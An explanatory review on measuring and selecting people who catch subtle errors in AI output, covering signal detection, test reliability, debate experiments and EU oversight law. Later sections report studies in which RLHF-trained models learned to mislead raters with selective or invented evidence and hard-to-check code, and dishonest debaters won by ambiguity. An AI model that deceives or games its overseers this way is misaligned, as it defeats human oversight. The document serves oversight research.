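# Measuring and selecting for human skill at catching subtle AI errors

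## What the skill is and why it matters who has it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write code, reports and scientific arguments, and people check much of that output before anyone relies on it. Some mistakes are easy to find because the program crashes or the sentence makes no sense, but others are hidden in work that reads well and looks finished. Researchers and companies want to know whether some people are reliably better at finding the hidden mistakes, whether a test can identify those people in advance, and whether the skill can be taught.

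Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself once given a goal. One task was to write a function that keeps a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ran and passed the automatic checks that came with the task, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. One reviewer might rerun the supplied example, get the expected total and hand the work in. Another might enter a charge of $50 and a refund of $50, expect zero, get $50 and so find the fault. Three quarters of the participants who encountered this bug fixed it, compared with 8% on the hardest of the six tasks.

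A *rater* is a person paid or asked to judge AI output. Companies also use the terms annotator, labeler and evaluator. A *subtle error* is a mistake in fluent, plausible output that a rater finds only by checking or reading closely. The refund bug was also a *planted error*, meaning that the experimenters inserted it on purpose and so knew what there was to find. With natural errors, nobody can say how many went unnoticed.

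The errors come in three kinds. The first is flawed reasoning, where a step does not follow or two parts of a text contradict each other, though each sentence sounds fine. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had trouble spotting contradictions in AI answers; they tended to fill the gaps themselves, and their scores stayed mostly positive. The second is false or invented evidence, which includes wrong facts and made-up sources. An AI system cited a nonexistent article to one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, for example. The third is hidden bugs, which are faults in code that runs normally but gives a wrong result in some cases or lets an attacker in. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but finding an invented source usually requires a search, and finding a bug may require a well-chosen test.

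So a person might be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read the same software specification, which contained three planted errors, and were asked only to identify any problems. All three noticed something wrong with the ethical error, a surveillance scheme with a buried opt-out. Only the programmer flagged the SQL injection vulnerability, which would let an attacker run database commands through an input field. Nobody explicitly identified the contradiction between real-time and batch processing, though the programmer came close. Three readers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results raise the possibility that what looks like a talent for catching errors is often just knowledge of the field.

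### How a missed error earns a reward

Developers use human judgments to shape AI systems as well as to inspect them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those picks, then adjust the AI system so that its answers score highly. This process measures which answers raters prefer, and doesn't directly measure whether those answers are true.

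A modest change in raters' *catch rate*, the share of flawed items that a person flags as flawed, can reverse the direction of training. Suppose one answer is sound but plain, another is polished but contains a wrong step, and raters prefer the polished one unless they catch the error. In the usual reward model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If 40% of raters catch the error, the flawed answer is preferred in 60% of comparisons and scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. If 60% catch it, the sound answer scores higher by the same margin.

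When each rater catches an error only 40% of the time, hiring more raters of the same quality does not help. If three of them vote independently, the majority catches the error only about 35% of the time. Real raters are also not independent, and collecting many ratings partly cancels out random slips but not the errors that most raters share. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human feedback. It places the problem under *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not fully check unaided.

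Human checking matters in evaluation too. A benchmark is a set of test items with an answer key, which people often validate. If they miss a wrong answer in the key, a system that answers correctly loses points and one that repeats the mistake gains them. Developers who choose between model versions by benchmark score can then end up choosing one that repeats the mistake.

People who use AI agents also review their work, approving plans, file changes and purchases, often many times an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the system can drift toward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely. Mitchell and colleagues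 describe this as a possible loop and do not measure it. They also note that developers are shifting from human feedback to feedback from AI models. That reduces the number of human ratings, but someone still has to judge whether the AI raters are right, which is hardly easier than rating the work directly.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies a related argument to AI agents that do safety research. Optimisation pressure removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are disproportionately those reviewers are least likely to catch. If that is right, errors will get harder to find even where they get rarer, and a company's test built from last year's errors may be a poor measure of who can catch this year's.

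### Irving and Askell's questions about judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) set out much of the research programme before AI systems were good enough to make it urgent. It is mainly about *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge can follow and check an argument they could never have produced. An honest debater can point out the flaw in a dishonest argument, so the judge only has to recognise it.

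The outcome of a debate then depends on the judge. Irving and Askell ask how skilled people are by default, and whether the result would be any good if developers picked a judge at random and gave them no training. People's average skill at judging average arguments is the wrong measure, because the debaters train against the judge and learn either to help that person or to exploit their weaknesses.

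Irving and Askell also ask whether good judges can be filtered from bad ones. They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Ideally, a filter would work without an independent source of truth, since the method is meant for questions that have none. But researchers need such a source at first to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell do not assume that good filters exist, and they warn that a filter could itself bias the choice of judges.

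For oversight, the most important of Irving and Askell's questions may be whether the ability carries over from one domain to another. Researchers can test a judge only on material where they know the answer, but must then trust the judge on material where they don't. Irving and Askell separate judging from knowledge, and say that expertise often fails to generalise but the ability to evaluate arguments might. That was a hope in 2019, and the programmer and the two psychologists are a small reason for caution about it. The remaining question for selecting raters is whether training helps. The candidates they list include practice, peer review, debiasing and argument mapping, in which people diagram an argument's structure.

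Irving and Askell thought that, in the best case, researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", like the superforecasters who outdid other amateurs and many professionals at predicting world events. The judge's skill would matter greatly because they expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. With a strong judge, the debaters would expose the judge's biases and supply reasoning the judge lacked. A weak judge would reward arguments that appealed to those biases, and training would produce more of them. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability.

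They acknowledged that this threshold model "is only intuition". The zone between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether most people are above or below it. Human trials have since shown that dishonest debaters can win by using ambiguous language. The reward-model calculation above has a similar tipping point, but only because it assumes that raters who miss an error prefer the flawed answer. If they had no preference, a low catch rate would weaken the training signal without reversing it.

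### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 14* page, the makers of these systems must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

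These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation.

Neither article specifies a test of competence or a minimum catch rate, so for now an employer could accept a degree, a morning's course or a job title as evidence of competence. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which may add detail. Technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

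The Act is more concrete about remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, it requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second checker helps only insofar as they catch errors the first one misses. As a more direct safeguard, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. They add that this is also workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt their work to score well on the measure.

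### Seeing, checking and acting

A rater who lets an error through may have been unable to see it, may not have bothered to check, or may have seen it and done nothing useful about it. All three look the same in a table of catch rates, but the remedies differ. Selection or teaching might help with the first, while the other two may depend more on time, incentives and authority.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. One video wrongly showed cells copying their DNA during prophase I of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An AI judge flagged the mistake. Paying closer attention to the video would not have helped these raters much, because they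 needed to know the biology or look it up.

Dissanayake and colleagues separated the stages most fully. They traced 71 attempts at tasks where the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied checks did not reveal:

| Where the review ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tests of a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
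| Evidence of the bug on the screen, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| Bug recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| Bug fixed | 28 |

In 6 of the 43 misses, participants simply did not check. In most of the others, they checked in ways that could not have exposed the bug. It is hard to say whether they lacked effort or skill. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, which suggests a lack of effort, but knowing which test would expose a bug is surely part of being able to see it. People who fixed the bug spent nearly twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on the repair. Participants also did not know when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

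How well people check also depends on circumstances. After three tasks the participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of bugs they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. About 92% made some extra check in the first round and 91% in the second, so the gain came from better checks and better reading of the results. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may both explain part of the gain. This matters for screening tests, because candidates who know they are being tested on finding errors will look for them. A high score shows that they can spot errors under those conditions, but not that they will look for them in routine work after fifty correct outputs in a row.

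Acting is the least studied of the three. Dong and colleagues secretly replaced some of their AI judge's scores with wrong ones. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, but revised their own ratings at similar rates, 21% for planted scores and 17% for correct ones. Dong and colleagues rightly conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings, but this is weak evidence of a failure to act, because an expert who spots a wrong AI score usually has good reason to keep their own. A clearer obstacle is that reporting an error can create extra work for the rater. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators checking AI-proposed labels had a weak tendency to underreport errors and so reduce their workload.

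Even with a full record of all three stages, two bugs per person are far too few to tell good checkers from lucky ones. Of the 35 people in the coding experiment with two usable hidden-bug tasks, 6 fixed both bugs, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If everyone had the same 39% chance on every task, we would expect about 5, 17 and 13 people in those three groups. The participants probably did differ in skill, though, since those who rated their Python higher fixed more bugs.

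## How the skill is measured, and how much measurement it takes

Two hidden bugs per person are too few to separate skill from luck. A longer test would still mislead if it counted only the errors people caught, because someone who flags every item has a perfect catch rate. So a test also needs sound items, so that the tester can record each person's *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items they wrongly flag.

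### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

Suppose two raters each read 20 flawed and 20 sound items in random order:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items flagged | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound items flagged | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All items judged correctly | 75% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.16 | −0.77 |

B catches more errors but also flags more than half of the sound items. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments on noisy evidence, separates skill from readiness to flag. It assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and a rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the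 threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The standard formulas, for which psychologists often turn to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, which gives a d' of 1.37. For B, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.60) is 0.253, which gives a d' of 1.03. A is somewhat reluctant to flag (positive c), and B is very ready to flag (negative c).

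The same formulas give the expected results if the two raters swapped thresholds. A would catch 93% of the errors at B's threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 53%. B would catch 64% at A's threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 25%. A does better at either threshold, so an employer who hired on catch rate alone would pick the wrong person. If a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, B might still be more useful today, but asking A to flag more is probably easier than making B more discerning.

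Raters' thresholds change with circumstances. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, the rarity of the fakes changed people's thresholds but not their d'. Raters' expectations may also affect their thresholds. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to evaluate an AI model's answers to 319 medical exam questions. Before the last 170, they told the doctors that the model did badly on that set. One doctor, who reviewed all 319, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The other doctors, as a group, did not change. The first doctor also matched the answer key more often after the warning, but the model was wrong on 80% of the questions, so simply disagreeing more often could have raised that score without any improvement in discrimination.

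False alarms can account for most of the difference between experts and beginners. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 untrained people 24 difficult pairs of prints each. The examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the novices wrongly declared a match on 52% of the pairs from different fingers, compared with 12% for the examiners. Calculated from these group-wide rates, d' is about 1.9 for the examiners and about 0.5 for the novices. Robson and colleagues advise testers to include equal numbers of matching and non-matching items, and to present as many as is practical.

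With only 20 items of each kind, d' is a rough estimate. The gap between A and B is 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.64, so it could easily be due to chance. The formula also gives no finite d' for a rater with no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. Testers usually add half an item to the count and one to the total, but this correction is arbitrary and can noticeably change the result on a short test.

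### How many items a test needs

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. Take a hypothetical group whose true catch rates, meaning the rates they would show over an endless supply of similar items, average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true variance is 0.10², or 0.010. Luck adds a variance of (0.60 × 0.40 − 0.010)/n, or 0.23/n, on a test with n flawed items. With 20 items that comes to 0.0115, so

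reliability = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0115) ≈ 0.47

More than half of the variation in scores is then luck. With 80 items the luck shrinks to 0.0029 and reliability rises to 0.78. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result without the variances. If a test with reliability r becomes k times longer, and the new items resemble the old ones, its reliability becomes

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For k = 4 and the unrounded r = 0.465, this is 1.86/2.395, or 0.78. For a two-item test like the pair of hidden bugs in the coding experiment, it is only 0.08. Reaching 0.90 would take about 207 flawed items.

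A tester with real data does not know the true variance, but can split the test into two halves, correlate people's scores on them, and put that correlation into the formula with k = 2. The result measures consistency within one sitting. To learn whether the differences between people last, the tester has to retest them on another day with new items.

Suppose an employer keeps the top tenth of candidates. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected advantage in true catch rate is

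1.755 × √reliability × 10 points

which is about 12 points with the short test and 15.5 with the long one. A perfect test would give 17.5. So even a 20-item test captures about two thirds of the possible gain, which is a better return than a reliability of 0.47 might suggest.

The people chosen will do worse on the job than their test scores suggest. On the short test, the top tenth would score about 86% on average, but their true average is only 72%. This is *regression to the mean*. People reach the top partly by skill and partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to the job. The best estimate of someone's true rate is the group mean plus the test's reliability times the distance of their score from that mean. A candidate who catches 18 of 20 errors (90%) should therefore expect to catch about 74% later. An employer who forgets this may conclude that good raters get worse once hired,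 or that a retraining course helped low scorers when they improved only because their luck returned to normal.

All these figures depend on the assumed spread in true catch rates. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the 80-item test would have a reliability of 0.46, and picking the top tenth would raise the average catch rate by about 6 points. Test designers therefore need to know how much people differ on the material in question before they can say how long a test must be.

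### From test score to job performance

*Predictive validity* is how well scores on a screening test predict performance on the real task. A perfectly reliable test can have none, for example if it measures skill at logic puzzles and the job is finding invented citations.

If true skill on the test's material correlates at 0.7 with true skill on the job, and people vary equally on both, the expected gains are multiplied by 0.7. They fall to 8.4 points for the 20-item test and 10.8 for the 80-item test. A 20-item test whose material matched the job exactly would still yield 12 points. In this example, an employer gains more from matching the items exactly to the job than from quadrupling the number of poorly matched ones.

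Predictive validity is hard to check because job performance is also measured with error. If the employer later scores each rater on 80 job items with known answers, the 20-item test will correlate with those scores at about 0.7 × √(0.47 × 0.78), or 0.42. That figure assumes the employer hired everyone who took the test. If it hired only the top tenth, their test scores are similar, and the correlation among them drops to about 0.19. This weakening of observed correlations when only people who passed a filter are studied is called *restriction of range*. A company that saw the 0.19 could easily decide its test was useless and abandon it, even though it had worked.

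The doctors in Recchia and colleagues' study illustrate both problems. Nine of them split the work of giving second opinions, and their own answers to the exam questions matched the key 51% to 59% of the time. Some of them answered about 35 questions, and a score on that many has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole range. The similar scores don't show that doctors in general are equally able, because all nine had already passed or nearly completed a long medical selection process.

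### Items of unequal difficulty

Counting correct answers treats every item alike. *Item response theory* instead estimates the properties of each item along with the ability of each person. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a person of ability θ catches an error is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person has an even chance of catching the error, and a is its discrimination, how sharply that chance rises as ability increases near b. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, people of ability 0 catch the error 12% of the time and people of ability 1 catch it 50% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 50%, so the item hardly separates the two groups.

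The information that an item provides about a person is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the person's chance of getting it right. For someone whose ability matches the items' difficulty, one item with an a of 2 provides as much information as 16 items with an a of 0.5. An error that strong candidates catch 97% of the time provides about a ninth as much information about them as an equally discriminating error that they catch half the time. A test for finding the very best raters can therefore be much shorter if its items are hard and discriminating.

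To estimate a and b, the tester first needs people, typically hundreds, to try the items. This produces a bank of interchangeable items, which helps with long-recognised threats to human tests. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists coaching and the exposure of items among these threats. The model must include sound items as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a rater who flags everything will appear to have enormous ability.

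### Scoring without an answer key

Irving and Askell hoped for a filter that would work without an independent source of truth. The simplest candidate scores raters by how often they agree with the majority. Khan and colleagues used an agreement filter in their debate experiments. Recchia and colleagues had several lawyers review the same arguments, then chose the lawyer whose annotations correlated best with the others' as the primary reviewer.

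Scoring raters by their agreement with the majority works when most people are right about most items, but with subtle errors it can reward the wrong people. If five independent raters each catch an error with probability 0.3, at least three of them catch it only about 16% of the time. A rater who catches it agrees with the majority only 35% of the time. If one of the five never flags anything, that rater agrees with the majority on 92% of these flawed items.

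Dawid and Skene proposed a more sophisticated method in 1979. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method gives weight to raters according to their estimated accuracy, and estimates that accuracy from the answers themselves. For flawed and sound items, it goes as follows:

1. Take the share of raters who flagged each item as a first guess at the probability that it is flawed.
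2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the truth, and compute each rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate, along with the overall share of flawed items.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recompute the probability that each item is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, one good rater can outweigh two weak ones. Suppose 20% of items are flawed. Rater 1 has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while raters 2 and 3 each have rates of 40% and 20%. If only rater 1 flags an item, the weight for "flawed" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058, and the weight for "sound" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.051. The item has a 53% chance of being flawed, but a majority vote would pass it.

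The method can work well when raters make consistent mistakes. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version to an AI system that identifies tissue from microscope slides, and recovered the system's main confusions, such as labeling heart as muscle, without seeing the correct labels. But the method assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) puts it, that annotators "have constant behavior" and that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. It also ignores differences in difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. Subtle errors break these assumptions because most readers miss the same error in a polished passage.

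Suppose, for example, that 10% of items contain an obvious error, 10% contain a subtle one, and the rest are sound. Four ordinary raters and one expert all flag 90% of the obvious errors and 5% of the sound items. The expert also flags 80% of the subtle errors, but the ordinary raters flag only 5% of them, the same rate as for sound items. These are exactly the answers we would expect if only 10% of items were flawed and the expert had a false-alarm rate of 13%. The calculation would therefore classify the subtle errors as sound and rank the best rater last. More items would not help, because this incorrect explanation satisfies every assumption of the method.

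Adding item difficulty to the model does not automatically let it describe an error that fools most people but not the best. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes one such extension, GLAD, which sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness. If β is positive, every rater with positive ability is right more than half the time. If β is negative, more able raters do worse, so neither case fits that kind of error.

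Some known answers are therefore hard to avoid. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to start the Dawid–Skene calculation when combining the judgments of two AI classifiers. Companies can mix in *gold questions*, items with a known answer, for a similar purpose. Either approach helps with subtle errors only if some of the items with known answers contain them.

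### Errors and legitimate disagreement

A rater who disagrees with all the others may have found an error, or the question may have more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the instructions allow several interpretations, so that one rater may consider both "yes" and "no" correct. If raters must choose one answer and half choose "yes", the group could be split between firm believers in each answer, or every rater could find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers cannot distinguish such cases unless the task has an option for every combination of acceptable answers.

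The researchers studied AI judges, but a company that ranks human raters against a single "correct" label has the same problem. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced human ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the alternative method. In one comparison on toxic comments, the best judge was ranked second worst. The datasets did not record which ratings each person would have accepted, so the researchers simulated that part under a range of assumptions, which makes the size of the effect less certain than its existence.

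A rater can also have good reasons to judge the same response differently at different times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that refuses to discuss a controversial hypothetical. A rater may value caution more one day and helpfulness more another. Such items make a test of error-catching less reliable without measuring skill.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend that test designers specify how to handle unclear cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it. Otherwise, designers can ask raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. In a test of error-catching, a cautious rater could use "maybe" to avoid ever being wrong. Robson and colleagues suggest recording inconclusive answers separately from forced choices, so a tester could ask for both. Instructions can also leave less room for legitimate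 disagreement by narrowing the question, for example by asking "Does step 4 follow from step 3?" instead of "Is this a good argument?"

### FindTheFlaws and the choice between planted and natural errors

A good test needs difficult material with errors that experts have marked, and such material is scarce. FindTheFlaws offers five datasets of long solutions and arguments:

| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws came from |
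|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted an error; the researchers reviewed and revised it |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions; experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted a bug; automated tests confirmed it |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
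| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Models' mistakes while arguing for assigned answers |

The annotations let a tester check whether a rater found the actual error. Someone who calls a flawed solution flawed for the wrong reason has made a lucky hit, which would still raise their measured skill (d'). The gap between flagging a flawed solution and finding its error can be large. In the 2026 version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report that a single clinician identified the marked error in only about 34% of the flawed medical answers. Expert programmers identified it in 26% of cases when judging arguments about code that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Some of these misses may be disagreements over how to describe the problem, because an AI model judged whether two descriptions matched, and the programmers often disagreed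 with one another.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones in important ways. For the science questions, the experts had to create a clear "first error" that other experts would agree on. Natural reasoning can fail in less clear-cut ways, such as by omitting a condition or choosing misleading evidence. Planting errors can also leave stylistic clues. In Python650, humans wrote the correct programs while GPT-4 had altered the flawed ones, so an observant rater might pick up on style instead of logic. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors are artificial and say that deceptive AI systems may produce a different mix of errors.

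A natural error gets into the answer key only if someone finds it. In the surgery arguments, a sentence counts as flawed if both reviewers object to it and as ambiguous if only one does. Of 2,383 sentences, 598 were flawed and 479 ambiguous. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of real flaws, 36% of those flaws would be labelled flawed, 48% ambiguous and 16% correct. The researchers likewise set aside 97 medical exam questions for which neither clinician had chosen the official answer. Cleaning a dataset this way removes bad items, but it may also remove the errors that would best identify exceptional raters.

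A tester could use both kinds and see whether the same people do well on each. The natural errors could come from cases where later events exposed the mistake, such as a program that failed in use. The main obstacle is time. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. At that pace, a test with 80 flawed items would take one person about 39 hours, and adding the sound items needed to measure false alarms would double that.

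## Experiments with flawed reasoning and misleading arguments

Experiments on misleading arguments have mostly given each person far fewer than 80 flawed items. They were usually designed more to compare oversight methods than to measure differences between people, but several still contain evidence on how much individuals differ and when those differences matter.

### Debate and consultancy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In debates, two copies of an AI model that had the full story argued for opposite answers. In *consultancy*, a single model argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it defended the wrong one about half the time. The models could quote the story, and the software showed judges which quotations were genuine.

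In the final test, 21 judges made 953 judgments. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

Accuracy varied more from judge to judge in consultancy than in debate, and the extra variation came from cases where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. This suggests that individual skill matters most when a persuasive source is wrong and no opponent contradicts it. Much everyday use of AI is like this, since people usually get one answer from one system.

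However, luck could produce much of this pattern. Each judge made about 45 judgments, and only about 11 of them involved a consultant with the wrong answer. If every judge had the same 65% chance of being right in those cases, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For debates, with about 23 per judge and an 88% chance of being right, it would be about 7 points. Khan and colleagues plot each judge's results but do not estimate how much of the spread is luck. They also warn that random assignment gave some judges more misleading consultants than others, which makes it hard to compare judges' skill in consultancy. The results therefore weakly suggest that there are stable differences between judges, but the study does not estimate how large they are.

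The researchers also read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments and labelled the causes. One judgment could have several, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of the wrong judgment | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge went along with an answer that had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread the exchange or overlooked evidence | 11% | 25% |
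| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 4% | 2% |
| Judge relied on a wrong intuition | 3% | 5% |
| Judge clicked the wrong answer by accident | 3% | 4% |
| AI defending the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| AI defending the right answer did not respond to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |

In debates, judges' failures contributed to at most 36% of the errors, or about 4 in every 100 debates. A flawless judge would have raised accuracy from 88% to at most about 92%. Most of the other errors came from weak debating. Often, the debater with the right answer missed a quotation that would have settled the question.

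Fault is harder to assign in consultancy. Khan and colleagues count the failure to extract evidence as a judge error, but a misleading consultant could avoid quoting the passages that proved it wrong, and the judge could not easily tell whether such passages existed. In half of the consultancies, another AI model asked the questions and the human judge only read the transcript. Judges who asked their own questions did not do significantly better. If we exclude the failure to extract evidence, judges' mistakes contributed to at most 35% of the errors, or about 8 in every 100 consultancies.

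Combining several judges' answers to the same question, with more weight given to confident answers, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Eliminating judge errors would have added only 4 points, so some of the gain probably came from differences between the debates. Each judge had read a separately generated transcript, and a debater that argued badly in one may have argued well in another.

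### What the judge filter hides

The 21 judges were selected in two stages. The annotation company Pareto first chose 30 people for their fluent English and strong general reasoning. They spent a week practising on 24 easier questions with feedback, then another week on 24 hard questions without it. Khan and colleagues then removed the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, and anyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality.

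They avoided selecting judges by accuracy because they wanted a procedure that would work where nobody knows the right answer. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy and by agreement gave very similar results. That is encouraging, but agreement scoring works best when most judges are right about most questions, as they were here.

The nine people who left did not take the final test, so the study cannot show how much the filter improved accuracy. The filter also made the remaining group more alike. Khan and colleagues conclude that debate is robust to variation in judge skill, but their human evidence comes only from people who passed both Pareto's vetting and their own filter. We can't tell from it how weak judges would do, or whether they would fall below the threshold that Irving and Askell imagined.

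### Models that learned to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built two reward models for training a small AI system to answer questions about long passages. They based one on human judgments from Khan and colleagues' project and the other on the preferences of people who compare chatbots online. They also trained a second system to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, nearly all of them simple.

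Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. These raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the system's output after it was trained, though its correctness barely changed. On questions that the system got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors the raters caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with the other. For programs, it fell by 18 percentage points.

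The raters reported that the question-answering system had begun to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle causal fallacies. The programming system wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and still passed all the raters' own tests. The training rewarded whatever got past the usual checks, although nobody had set out to train either system to deceive.

Wen and colleagues report averages, so it is unclear whether the best raters' catch rates fell as much as the others'. If training exploits the checks that most people make, someone who checks in unusual ways might keep an advantage, but they did not test this. Their results show that a catch rate depends on the system that produced the errors. A company that had screened these raters on the first version of the question-answering system would have overestimated their catch rate on the second by about 24 points.

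These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a long passage. But when later experiments gave people more time, many still accepted plausible wrong answers.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Most AI systems in use are usually right, unlike a consultant that is wrong half the time. Some of the researchers behind FindTheFlaws therefore studied a more realistic case in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), telling participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and the participants had good reason to believe the AI.

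In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They answered each question alone, then again after questioning GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's original answers.

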